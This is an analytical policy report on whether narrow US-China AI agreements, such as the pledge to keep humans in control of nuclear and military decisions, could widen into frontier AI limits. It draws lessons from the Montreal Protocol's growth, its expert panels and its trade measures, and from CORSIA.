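# Whether narrow AI agreements lead to broader limits or block them

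## What is a narrow AI agreement, and what would show that it widened or blocked limits?

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have begun to make small agreements about it. In 2024 they affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 their presidents applied the same idea to military decisions more generally. Neither pledge limits how capable an AI system may become. In other fields, small agreements have sometimes led to larger ones and sometimes not. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, began with eight chemicals and now covers about a hundred. CORSIA, a 2016 scheme under which airlines offset some of the carbon dioxide from international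 flights, has not grown in that way, and its defenders now cite it to argue against stronger regulation.

### Narrow agreements and frontier limits

A narrow agreement restricts one use, capability, input or group of actors and leaves the rest of the technology unrestricted. Frontier limits are general restrictions on developing or deploying the most capable AI systems, whatever their use.

One detailed proposal for frontier limits is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while building a model. The treaty would ban every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave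 smaller runs alone. The ban would constrain developers immediately, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in use when the treaty was drafted, took about four times the permitted maximum. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes a less strict design, in which the signatories raise a cap on training computation in steps as they meet agreed conditions.

An agreement can be narrow in four ways. The nuclear pledge of 2024 is narrow by use, because it concerns a single decision and leaves the same software free for everything else. A ban on systems that can design new biological weapons would be narrow by capability. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, suggests separate agreements for such systems, arguing that a treaty covering all AI development would be infeasible. The Secure Chips Agreement proposed in *Domestic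 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would be narrow by input. It borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and applies to state-of-the-art AI chips. An agreement is narrow by membership when it binds only some of the actors who matter, such as a promise between two presidents.

These categories overlap (the November 2026 pledge is narrow by use and by membership), and there is no sharp line between narrow agreements and frontier limits. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, so a strict enough agreement on chips would in effect be a frontier limit. The November pledge is far from that. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the pledge.

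Washington and Beijing have agreed to some steps that don't restrict either country. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats these as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding between rivals without limiting what they may build. They include no enforcement or verification. A confidence-building measure is therefore not a narrow agreement in the strict sense, but we can ask the same questions about it because it may make such an agreement easier to reach or serve as an excuse for not making one.

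### Three ways to grow

An agreement's scope is what it covers, its stringency is how much it requires, and its participation is who has joined. An agreement can grow in one of these and stall in another. CORSIA, run by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, has gained members but still covers only carbon dioxide from international flights. AINonline (2026) counts 126 states in the current voluntary phase, and from 2027 the scheme becomes mandatory for almost all international flights among ICAO member states. The Montreal Protocol grew in both participation and scope. It went from 24 countries at the signing to 197 within twenty-five years, according to UNEP's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone Protection*. Its list of chemicals also lengthened.

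Whether an AI limit has any effect could depend on which countries join it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

Stringency is hard to measure because AI keeps improving under a fixed cap on computation. Finke notes that even a cap set below what developers commonly use would not halt progress, since better data and algorithms would keep raising what a given amount of computation can achieve. A cap that stays at the same figure for five years therefore becomes looser in effect. Scope is also hard to measure when the wording is vague. In one interview, Bessent described the November pledge first as covering "any military decisions"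 that AI makes and then as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The second version leaves out many decisions. If a later text said "all military decisions", it would be hard to tell whether the scope had grown or the two governments had only written down what they originally meant.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves binding limits to later protocols. A protocol is a further treaty that states negotiate under such a convention, and it usually contains the specific obligations. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was negotiated under the Vienna Convention of 1985. As Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) explains, that convention required no direct action against any chemical but obliged its members to cooperate in working out measures. A framework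 convention is in a sense the reverse of a narrow agreement, because it starts with a wide scope and almost no stringency. Ratification is the act by which a state formally consents to be bound by a treaty, often after a vote in its legislature.

### Ratchet, ceiling or neither

An agreement is a ratchet if states widen or tighten it step by step and seldom undo the earlier steps. It is a ceiling if it weakens or blocks stronger measures, so that no one does more than it requires. It is inert if it makes wider limits neither more nor less likely. An agreement that stops growing may be inert, though people who forget that possibility tend to read every such agreement as a ceiling.

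In *Stepping Stone or Stumbling Block* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Brewster examines the same problem in American climate bills. She separates a partial measure's static effect, what it achieves directly, from its dynamic effect, how it changes the pros and cons of the next decision. For instance, a country that has already set up a market in emission permits will find a carbon tax much harder to adopt than it would have been at the start. The two effects can point in opposite directions. A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch might be well worth having for its static effect even if it did nothing to bring about frontier limits, or made them slightly less likely. The terms ratchet, ceiling and inert all describe the dynamic effect.

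Economists have debated a close parallel since 1991, when Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade blocs were "building blocks" of worldwide free trade or "stumbling blocks" to it. *Big-Think Regionalism* (Baldwin, 2008) surveys the theories that followed, which support either answer depending on their assumptions. The data have not settled the question either. Limão's *Preferential vs. Multilateral Trade Liberalization* reviews studies in which the preferential deals of the United States and the European Union held back their general tariff cuts in the Uruguay Round, the world trade talks that finished in 1994. In *Are Trade Blocs Building or Stumbling Blocks?*, Baldwin and Seghezza looked for the same effect in more than a million observations from 23 large trading nations. If regional deals displaced general tariff cuts, general tariffs should be high where regional tariffs are low.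 They found that the two rise and fall together, and one interpretation is that the blocs neither helped nor hindered general tariff cuts. Nobody can run a regression of that sort on a handful of AI agreements, most of them recent, so the evidence has to come from following individual cases closely.

### Four tests

The growth test is whether scope, stringency or participation increased after the first agreement. It is the easiest test to apply, but it has to look beyond the text, because an agreement can grow on paper with little practical effect. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young 2011) distinguishes outputs (rules and institutions), outcomes (changes in what people do) and progress on the problem itself. In one set of 37 cases that Young cites, half of the regimes changed behavior and about a third played a significant part in solving the problem.

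The other precaution is to avoid judging an agreement at its signing or during a quiet period. Young describes the ozone regime as going "from strength to strength" and the climate regime as a case of "arrested development", while the Antarctic Treaty System developed in fits and starts. A judgement of the Antarctic system made during a quiet period would have been wrong. Statements made at the signing are also of little help. A Q&A carried by EUbusiness described CORSIA, the 2016 aviation deal, as "a positive first step forward" that needed enhancing over time, which is what one would expect to read about a future ratchet.

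The *tracing test* is whether the later step can be traced to the earlier one. Good evidence would be that the same body negotiated both agreements, that the second text amends or builds on the first, or that inspectors hired for the first agreement now check compliance with the second. Without links like these, two agreements in a row may only share a cause. For example, an alarming accident could push governments to make a modest pledge one year and sign a strict treaty three years later, when they would have signed the treaty even without the pledge. Similar wording is weak evidence. Lonergan observes that the Chinese statement of September 2026, that AI must remain under human control, echoes the nuclear pledge of 2024. This is compatible with a narrow agreement leading to broader limits, but diplomats also reuse phrases because they are safe.

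The *citation test* is whether opponents of wider limits cite the narrow agreement as a reason to stop. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed extending the EU's carbon market to more international flights, and ICAO objected the same day that this would undermine CORSIA, "the only global market-based measure" for such emissions. That is a clear positive result, but it shows only that the agreement supplied an argument, not that the argument worked or that the objectors would have kept quiet without it. An industry facing a costly rule will look for arguments against it. The result means more when the people persuaded had previously favored the stronger measure.

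The counterfactual test is whether broader limits would have passed without the narrow agreement. Part of the evidence is what governments were considering before the agreement and what became of those proposals. If they dropped a stronger draft when they signed the weaker one, that suggests a ceiling. If the stronger draft remained under consideration and later passed, or if no stronger draft existed, the case for a ceiling is much weaker.

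### Why the counterfactual is the hardest

Researchers on environmental treaties have struggled with this for decades, and a formula of theirs makes the difficulty plain. It scores a regime's effectiveness as

E = (AP − NR) / (CO − NR)

where AP is actual performance, NR is what would have happened with no regime, and CO is the collective optimum, the best result the parties could have reached together. Suppose that a group of countries emits 60 units of some pollutant under a treaty and that the ideal figure is 20. If they would have emitted 100 without the treaty, it scores 0.5. If they would have cut to 70 of their own accord, it scores 0.2. The difference comes entirely from a number that nobody can observe.

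Analysts have tried to estimate that number by using game theory to work out what each state would do if it pursued only its own interest, and by asking experts. In 2003 Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, answered Young's objections to both methods. They accepted that a game often has several possible outcomes, with no sure way to tell which one states would have reached, and that such models leave out changes in technology and the economy. They rejected Young's complaint that the approach must assume the worst about life without a treaty. Careless analysts can still make that mistake, and if they assume that nothing would have happened otherwise, they will credit the treaty with everything that did. Comparing members with non-members does not solve the problem, because states choose whether to join, and those that do are likely to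 be the ones that would have acted anyway. Isaksen (2018), writing on air pollution treaties, calls finding a credible counterfactual for voluntary joiners the fundamental problem.

The problem is worse for narrow AI agreements because the outcome is a rare political event, whereas the pollution studies used a quantity that could be measured every year. Suppose a narrow agreement cuts the chance of frontier limits within ten years from 10 percent to 5 percent. Halving the chance would make the agreement a serious obstacle to those limits. But an observer ten years later would most probably see no frontier limits whether or not states had signed, and so would learn almost nothing from the outcome. The same is true of an agreement that doubles the chance from 5 percent to 10 percent.

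For this reason, the counterfactual test relies on proposals, which leave records, and its results need support from the other three tests. But negotiators who expect a proposal to fail may never make it, leaving no record of what the narrow agreement displaced. Scher and colleagues conceded in November 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not yet exist. A narrow agreement signed under such conditions displaces no active government proposal. If it blocks broader limits, it will do so later, when an accident or a change of government makes frontier limits politically possible and officials reply that they already have an agreement on AI.

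## How did the Montreal Protocol grow from eight chemicals to about a hundred?

The Montreal Protocol is the usual example of a narrow agreement that widened. It passes the growth test on scope, stringency and participation. It also passes the tracing test, because the Meeting of the Parties adopted every later limit as a revision of the 1987 text.

### From no limits to HFCs, 1985–2016

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The first UN plan of action came in March 1977 and treaty negotiations began in 1981, according to the *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The Vienna Convention, a framework convention without binding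 limits, followed only in March 1985.

Countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used to put out fires. The 1987 version of *Article 2*, published by the treaty's UN office, the Ozone Secretariat, required countries to hold their CFC consumption to its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. For halons, it required only a freeze, starting in 1992. The cut to 50 percent would take effect unless the parties canceled it by a two-thirds vote, with the countries in favor also accounting for two-thirds of CFC consumption.

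The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country cannot escape a limit by closing its factories and buying abroad. Each limit applies to the combined total for a group of chemicals. To calculate that total, the parties multiply the tonnes of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of a standard CFC. Methyl bromide, a pesticide gas, has a weight of 0.6 in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Annexes* (2019), so ten tonnes of it count as six.

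The parties replaced the 1987 schedule before most of it took effect. The table below lists the main revisions. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are mostly refrigerants that replaced CFCs. Hydrobromofluorocarbons (HBFCs) are chemically similar to the halons, and carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform are solvents.

| Year and place | Substances added | Limits and rules |
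|---|---|---|
| 1985, Vienna | None | Duty to cooperate on research and data |
| 1987, Montreal | Five CFCs, three halons | CFCs to fall by half; halons frozen |
| 1990, London | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | Tighter schedules; Multilateral Fund |
| 1992, Copenhagen | HCFCs, HBFCs, methyl bromide | Tighter schedules; procedure for countries that break the limits |
| 1995, Vienna | None | Lower cap on HCFCs |
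| 1997, Montreal | None | Tighter schedules; licenses for imports and exports; ban on methyl bromide trade with countries outside the Copenhagen Amendment |
| 1999, Beijing | Bromochloromethane | Further HCFC controls; reporting on quarantine uses of methyl bromide |
| 2007, Montreal | None | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 |
| 2016, Kigali | HFCs | Cuts of 80 to 85 percent by 2036–2047 |

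The limits on the first eight chemicals became much stricter. *Summary of Montreal Protocol Control Measures*, from the southern African research center SARDC, lists the end of 1995 as developed countries' deadline for phasing out CFCs. The 1987 text would still have allowed them 80 percent of their 1986 level then. Halons went from a freeze to a phase-out by the end of 1993.

The number of chemicals is only a rough guide to how much the protocol broadened. Much of the jump to about a hundred came in 1992, when the parties listed two families of chemicals, the HCFCs and the HBFCs. Developing countries got no extra time to phase out HBFCs, which suggests that their industries depended little on them. The list also grew because manufacturers replaced restricted chemicals with substitutes that later needed limits too. HCFCs replaced many CFCs, and HFCs then replaced both.

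The Protocol went beyond ozone-depleting chemicals when it added HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that the legal basis for adding them was the Vienna Convention, which obliges its members to protect health and the environment, including against changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. Adding them was also practical because the Protocol already had a method for phasing out refrigerants by limiting production and consumption, while the UN climate treaties deal with emissions.

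Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries must cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 percent by 2045, and a smaller group that starts later, including India, must cut them by 85 percent by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The size of the amendment's benefit depends on what emissions would have been without it. The Secretariat projects that they would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050, from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 4.26 billion.

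### How the parties tighten and add limits

The parties review the evidence before they revise the protocol. Article 6 requires them to reassess the control measures at least every four years, and three expert panels carry out most of that assessment. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the consequences for people and ecosystems, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes and their cost. The technology panel alone has more than 150 unpaid experts and writes up to 18 reports a year, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Its members also attend the talks, where negotiating groups often begin by questioning them, so delegates who argue that some use has no substitute have to do so in front of people who have studied the question.

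Once an assessment is in, the parties have two legal routes. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. Under the current version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, it works as follows:

1. The Secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting.
2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
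4. The UN notifies all parties, and six months later the adjustment binds every one of them, including any that voted against it.

In 1987, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. A few heavy consumers could therefore together block an adjustment, no matter how many other countries wanted it. The present rule gives developing countries as a group the same power to block as developed countries.

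In practice, an adjustment takes about eight months to go from adoption to legal force, and no legislature has to vote in between. The parties adopted the London adjustments on June 29, 1990, and the changes took effect on March 7, 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). A later set took almost as long, from December 7, 1995 to August 5, 1996, according to the notice in the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1995).

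Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This can take much longer, as the Kigali Amendment shows. The parties adopted it in October 2016, and it came into force in January 2019, after at least 20 had ratified it. By November 2025 it had 169 ratifications, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025). Madagascar became the 174th country to ratify on August 10, 2026, and had to wait 90 days before the amendment applied to it, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026). In October 2026 the Secretariat counted 175 ratifications, from parties with more than 92 percent of the world's population. It had urged all 198 parties to the Protocol to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary that month, but 23 had not.

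The older amendments have nearly universal support, with 197 ratifications each, so slow ratification has not usually meant permanent refusal. The difference in speed still matters because the parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical within a year, which makes even a weak first limit worth having. Since 1987, Article 2 has also allowed any country to take stricter measures than the treaty requires.

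### Trade bans, delay and money

The Protocol restricted trade with non-members from the start. The 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* gave members one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. The current version also bans exports of the chemicals to non-members. It provides for bans on products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and requires members to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. A non-member can be exempted if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies with the limits.

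The most useful part of Article 4 for expanding the treaty is its ninth paragraph. Under it, a country that belongs to the Protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. In a fax, the Global Atmosphere Division (1993), a government office, explained that countries would face a ban on trade in the chemicals added in London (additional CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform) unless they ratified the London Amendment or supplied the required data by a deadline that year. Even a country that had joined the original treaty could therefore face trade bans if it stayed out of an amendment. That pressure does not yet apply to HFCs, because the Kigali Amendment delays its trade ban until 2033.

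The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time and money. Article 5 applies to those that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person when they joined. They could increase their use for a while before their limits began. According to SARDC, developed countries had to phase out CFCs by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010, and the gap for methyl chloroform was about twenty years. The threshold limited the damage from these delays by excluding countries that used a great deal per person.

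The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in London in 1990, pays the extra costs that a country bears because of the treaty, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to another gas. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, and the parties refill it every three years. In 2023 they agreed on just under $1 billion, the largest sum so far.

The latest round was much smaller. Before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, the technology panel estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported. The parties settled on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The total is a little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. Tight budgets in donor countries probably played a part, but the smaller total doesn't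 necessarily show a loss of commitment. Delegates at a preparatory meeting had also pointed out that a significant amount of the previous billion was unspent and that the estimates needed to be more accurate. The shortfall will matter most if developing countries start to miss their HFC targets for lack of money.

### One chemical from start to finish

The 1987 Protocol did not restrict HCFC-22, a gas used in many air conditioners, and manufacturers could turn to it as CFCs became scarce. HCFC-22 damages ozone less than CFCs do, but it still causes some damage, and in 1992 the Copenhagen Amendment brought it and the other HCFCs under control. According to SARDC's schedule, developed countries had to freeze their HCFC consumption from 1996, cut it by 35 percent by 2004 and end it by 2020.

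The parties began to tighten the cap on HCFCs before the freeze had started. A developed country's cap was its 1989 HCFC consumption plus a small percentage of its 1989 CFC consumption, which allowed firms to switch from CFCs to HCFCs. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, from December 1995, lowered that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8. A country that had consumed 1,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs in 1989 lost three tonnes of its allowance. The lower cap became law eight months later without needing approval from the country's legislature.

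The Beijing Amendment of 1999 added controls on HCFC production, and from January 2004 members had to ban trade in HCFCs with countries that had not accepted the limits. In 2007 the parties used an adjustment to bring the phase-out in developing countries forward by ten years. The Multilateral Fund is still paying for the phase-out. The technology panel's first estimate for 2027–2029 allotted between $451 million and $573 million to HCFCs (Ozone Secretariat, *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth Meeting*, 2026).

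Enforcement came late. North Korea exceeded its limits on HCFC production and consumption, and the parties cautioned it at three annual meetings. In November 2025 they suspended its right to trade HCFCs with other members until it complies, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes as the first such suspension in the Protocol's history. North Korea had sent no delegation, and the decision passed without real debate. Because North Korea's economy is small and isolated, the suspension is only a modest test of the parties' willingness to enforce the rules.

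Developing countries must end their ordinary use of HCFC-22 by 2030. From then until 2040, they may still use HCFCs to service existing equipment, at an average of 2.5 percent of their 2009–2010 level per year. The last permitted use will come 48 years after the first limits.

### Where growth was slow or stopped

After Beijing in 1999, the parties did not add another chemical for 17 years, and an observer in 2012 could reasonably have concluded that the Protocol had finished growing. Governments first proposed adding HFCs in 2009. The Secretariat describes seven years of detailed negotiation before the parties agreed to add them on the morning of October 15, 2016, after an all-night session. HFC consumption was then growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, enough to double in five to seven years. The HFC industry therefore grew much larger during the delay, partly because the Protocol itself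 limited older gases.

Other listed chemicals have kept important exemptions. Developed countries had to end consumption of methyl bromide, which farmers use to kill pests in soil, by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. The schedule also allowed "critical use" exemptions after those dates for growers who had no workable substitute. Fumigation of traded goods for quarantine does not count toward the limits. In 1999, seven years after they listed the chemical, the parties agreed to report how much they used for that purpose, but they did not cap it.

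The treaty has covered halons since 1987, but one of them, halon 1301, still protects aircraft from fire because the aviation industry lacks an effective replacement. Airlines rely on recovered and recycled stocks. The working group that prepares the treaty's annual meetings was still discussing the problem in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

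A larger gap is feedstocks, chemicals that a factory uses up in making other chemicals. Article 1 excludes them from the definition of production (*Montreal Protocol Substances Ozone*). The exemption makes sense if almost none of the feedstock escapes. Recent findings suggest that emissions are well above what experts had assumed, and the scientific panel told delegates in 2025 that production for feedstock was rising, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 6 November 2025* (2025). Some countries at that meeting asked only for more analysis and voluntary information, but others objected to the burden and the talks failed. Feedstocks were not on the provisional agenda for 2026. The exemption also qualifies the Secretariat's claim that the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

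Factories also use HCFC-22 as a feedstock. Making it creates a by-product, HFC-23, that warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century. The Kigali Amendment covers HFC-23, yet atmospheric measurements imply that emissions in 2023 were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than countries' reports can explain, equivalent to roughly 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The scientific panel traced 30 to 50 percent of the unexplained amount to eastern China. Chinese delegates replied that they were working with researchers to find the sources and asked why other countries were not investigating their own emissions.

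The panels can therefore detect a violation or an error that national reports miss, but they cannot make a government correct it. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged countries to share their measurements voluntarily. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures to strengthen import and export licensing.

Nitrous oxide has never been on the list, although it too destroys ozone. Much of it comes from fertilized soil. The Protocol's basic formula, production plus imports minus exports, works for a gas that a few companies make and sell in cylinders. It can't measure a gas that escapes from millions of fields, so the parties could not control nitrous oxide just by adding it to an annex. They would need a different kind of limit, and the agenda for their 2026 meeting contained no proposal for one.

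## Why did the Montreal Protocol grow, and do those causes hold for AI?

Researchers broadly agree on the order of events but disagree about what caused them. Some credit the treaty's expert panels and regular reviews, which showed governments and companies which chemicals they could do without and so made tighter limits easier to defend. Others credit economic interests, because a few large chemical companies expected to profit from replacements for CFCs, and trade bans made it costly for a country to stay outside the treaty. The disagreement matters for AI because diplomats can copy a review clause into any treaty, but not an industry that gains from the treaty's expansion.

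### Institutions or interests

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator at Montreal, believed the treaty set off the search for CFC substitutes. Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) describes how this could have worked. Once companies believed the chemicals were going away, they stopped fighting the limits and began looking for alternatives. Their progress gave the expert panels grounds to recommend tighter limits, which made companies search harder. Temporary exemptions for essential uses kept hard cases from delaying the rest. Sabel and Victor, in *Fixing the Climate*, call this experimentalist governance: governments set a provisional goal, let companies and regulators try out ways of meeting it, and revise the goal as they learn.

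The economist Scott Barrett and the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre give more weight to interests. Barrett's theory predicts that countries sign environmental treaties only when the cost to them is low, which implies that the Montreal Protocol required little more than they would have done anyway. He also credits the trade restrictions with solving the enforcement problem. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) apply similar reasoning to DuPont, then the world's largest CFC producer. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers a new and better market.

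A company can profit from limits on its own product if it also makes the replacement. Suppose a refrigerant costs one dollar a kilogram and its replacement costs three. While both are legal, almost nobody buys the replacement. If governments ban the cheap one everywhere, customers have to pay three dollars, and the few companies that can make the replacement share the sales. *DU PONT*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace, describes control of the replacement market as DuPont's aim all along.

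The 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, partly fits this account. Honeywell and DuPont had developed a replacement for the HFC used in car air conditioners and stood to sell more of it under a global limit on HFCs. Yet the talks took seven years, and buyers in developing countries faced higher prices, so willing producers were evidently not enough to secure an agreement.

### What the patents show

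The two schools disagree about whether companies already had substitutes when governments signed the protocol in 1987. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, tested this by searching US patents for the names of 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. There were few such patents before 1987 and the number was not rising, but it climbed steeply afterwards.

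A general boom in chemical research could have produced the same curve. Dugoua therefore compared the 14 molecules with a group of air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that have similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. Relative to that group, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400 percent and scientific articles by 500 percent. Comparing the substitutes with a mix of the pollutants weighted to resemble them gave smaller increases, of about 135 and 180 percent. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both comparisons show a large increase.

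Patents on substitutes rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had developed substitutes earlier and kept them secret until the treaty gave them a reason to file, patents should have jumped right after the signing and then leveled off. Patents also rose about as much for molecules that had no use in consumer goods, which is evidence against public alarm about the ozone hole as the cause. Dugoua's method can't separate the effect of the 1987 text from what followed, because her main patent comparison runs to 1992 and includes the London revisions. She measured the effect of the whole early regime, including the expectation of tighter limits.

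Other evidence suggests that industry had not moved away from CFCs before the protocol was signed. Manufacturers began research on substitutes in the late 1970s but dropped it around 1981, according to a history by Edward Parson that Dugoua cites. They expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation. World CFC consumption kept rising after the signing and reached 1.3 million tons in 1989, according to the environmental site PlenaMata. DuPont announced in March 1988, six months after the signing, that it would stop making CFCs, according to a teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026).

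These findings weaken the claim that substitutes were ready, but much of the explanation based on interests still holds. Chemists had known some of the substitute molecules since the 1930s, but companies lacked a reason to spend money on making them cheaply, testing whether they were toxic and redesigning equipment to use them. The treaty gave them that reason, and companies that invested then stood to gain from further limits. The treaty therefore created much of the interest that drove its growth after 1987.

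Dugoua's model builds on this idea and also answers Barrett. Countries agree to a modest first limit because they expect it to be cheap. If the limit is binding, companies do research to comply with it, and that research lowers the cost of going further, so a stricter limit is cheap enough to sign at the next meeting. In her account, the trade restrictions matter because they convinced companies that the limits would hold.

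An earlier restriction on CFCs, which companies could meet without research, did little to make the next one easier. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, and several other countries did the same. Companies switched to pump sprays and other cheap alternatives, and patents on the 14 substitutes did not rise. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in 1980 to freeze the remaining uses, industry blocked the proposal. The ban reduced CFC use in aerosols, but growth in the remaining uses soon made up for the reduction.

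### When the next step has no profitable substitute

If institutions drove the growth, the parties should be able to take such a step, though more slowly, with exemptions while the panels look for alternatives. If interests drove it, the treaty should stall, because no company gains from the next limit and several lose. Dugoua's model implies that the outcome depends on whether research can bring the cost down.

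The Protocol's hard cases suggest that both institutions and company interests drove its growth. The parties ended halon production and most farm use of methyl bromide even though some uses had no good substitute, but they never capped methyl bromide for quarantine or closed the feedstock exemption. Institutions apparently extended the limits somewhat beyond what benefited companies, provided that the parties could exempt the hardest uses and still cut most of the total.

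Exempting hard cases would be a poor basis for a frontier limit, because the hard cases are the most capable systems, and without them there would be nothing left to restrict.

### Do the causes hold for AI?

Each chemical added to the Montreal Protocol required the same kind of commitment as the last, so the parties could reuse the formula for consumption, the reporting forms and the panels. A pledge about AI in nuclear launch can grow in the same way, by adding other military decisions. A frontier limit would require a different kind of commitment because it would restrict the AI system itself, whatever its use. To carry it out, governments would have to count chips and inspect data centers, and a pledge about their own chain of command gives them no practice in either. Like the spray can ban, the nuclear pledge covers a use that governments could give up with little difficulty, and complying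 with it does not make the next step easier.

An agreement on AI chips would be a better starting point than one on uses of AI, because officials could use the same records to enforce a cap on training and, later, a lower cap. Lowering an existing cap would be much like an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol, whereas moving from restricting uses to restricting the technology itself is difficult.

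The comparison between CFCs and AI is weakest on substitutes. People who bought CFCs wanted cold food and clean microchips, and other chemicals could provide both. People who buy frontier AI want capability, which is what a frontier limit would restrict. Battistoni, in *We need political not technological innovation*, makes a similar objection to using the Montreal Protocol as a model for climate policy. CFCs were one product among many for their makers, whereas oil companies depend on fossil fuels. She compares a CFC market worth $2.2 billion in 1987 with oil and gas revenue of $2.5 trillion in 2019. Specialist AI companies are closer to the oil companies. Anthropic, for example, earns its money from the kind of model that a frontier limit would restrict.

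The comparison may still partly hold, however. Some customers could manage with older models or with specialized systems, such as ones that only drive cars. A government that wants the most capable AI mainly because a rival might build it first would instead need good evidence that the rival had stopped. Better verification methods could therefore help an AI agreement grow as cheaper refrigerants helped the Montreal Protocol, by reducing what governments expect to lose by taking the next step. An early agreement that funded or required such methods could grow this way even with no substitute for the most capable AI.

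Limits can also encourage research that defeats their purpose. A cap on training computation would reward developers for getting more capability out of each permitted operation. The Montreal Protocol had a milder version of this problem, because the HCFCs that replaced CFCs still damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs had. A model that reaches the same capability with a tenth of the computation is just as dangerous as the original, and more developers can afford to train it.

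It is also hard to say what AI negotiators would measure. Ozone scientists could measure the thickness of the layer and estimate the damage done by a tonne of each chemical. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no comparable scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Even a perfect scale of capability would not measure harm, since a more capable system may be safer or better guarded than a weaker one. The lack of such measures probably matters more for tightening an agreement than for starting one. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before scientists firmly attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, but the later steps, which set percentages and dates for each group of chemicals, relied on measurement.

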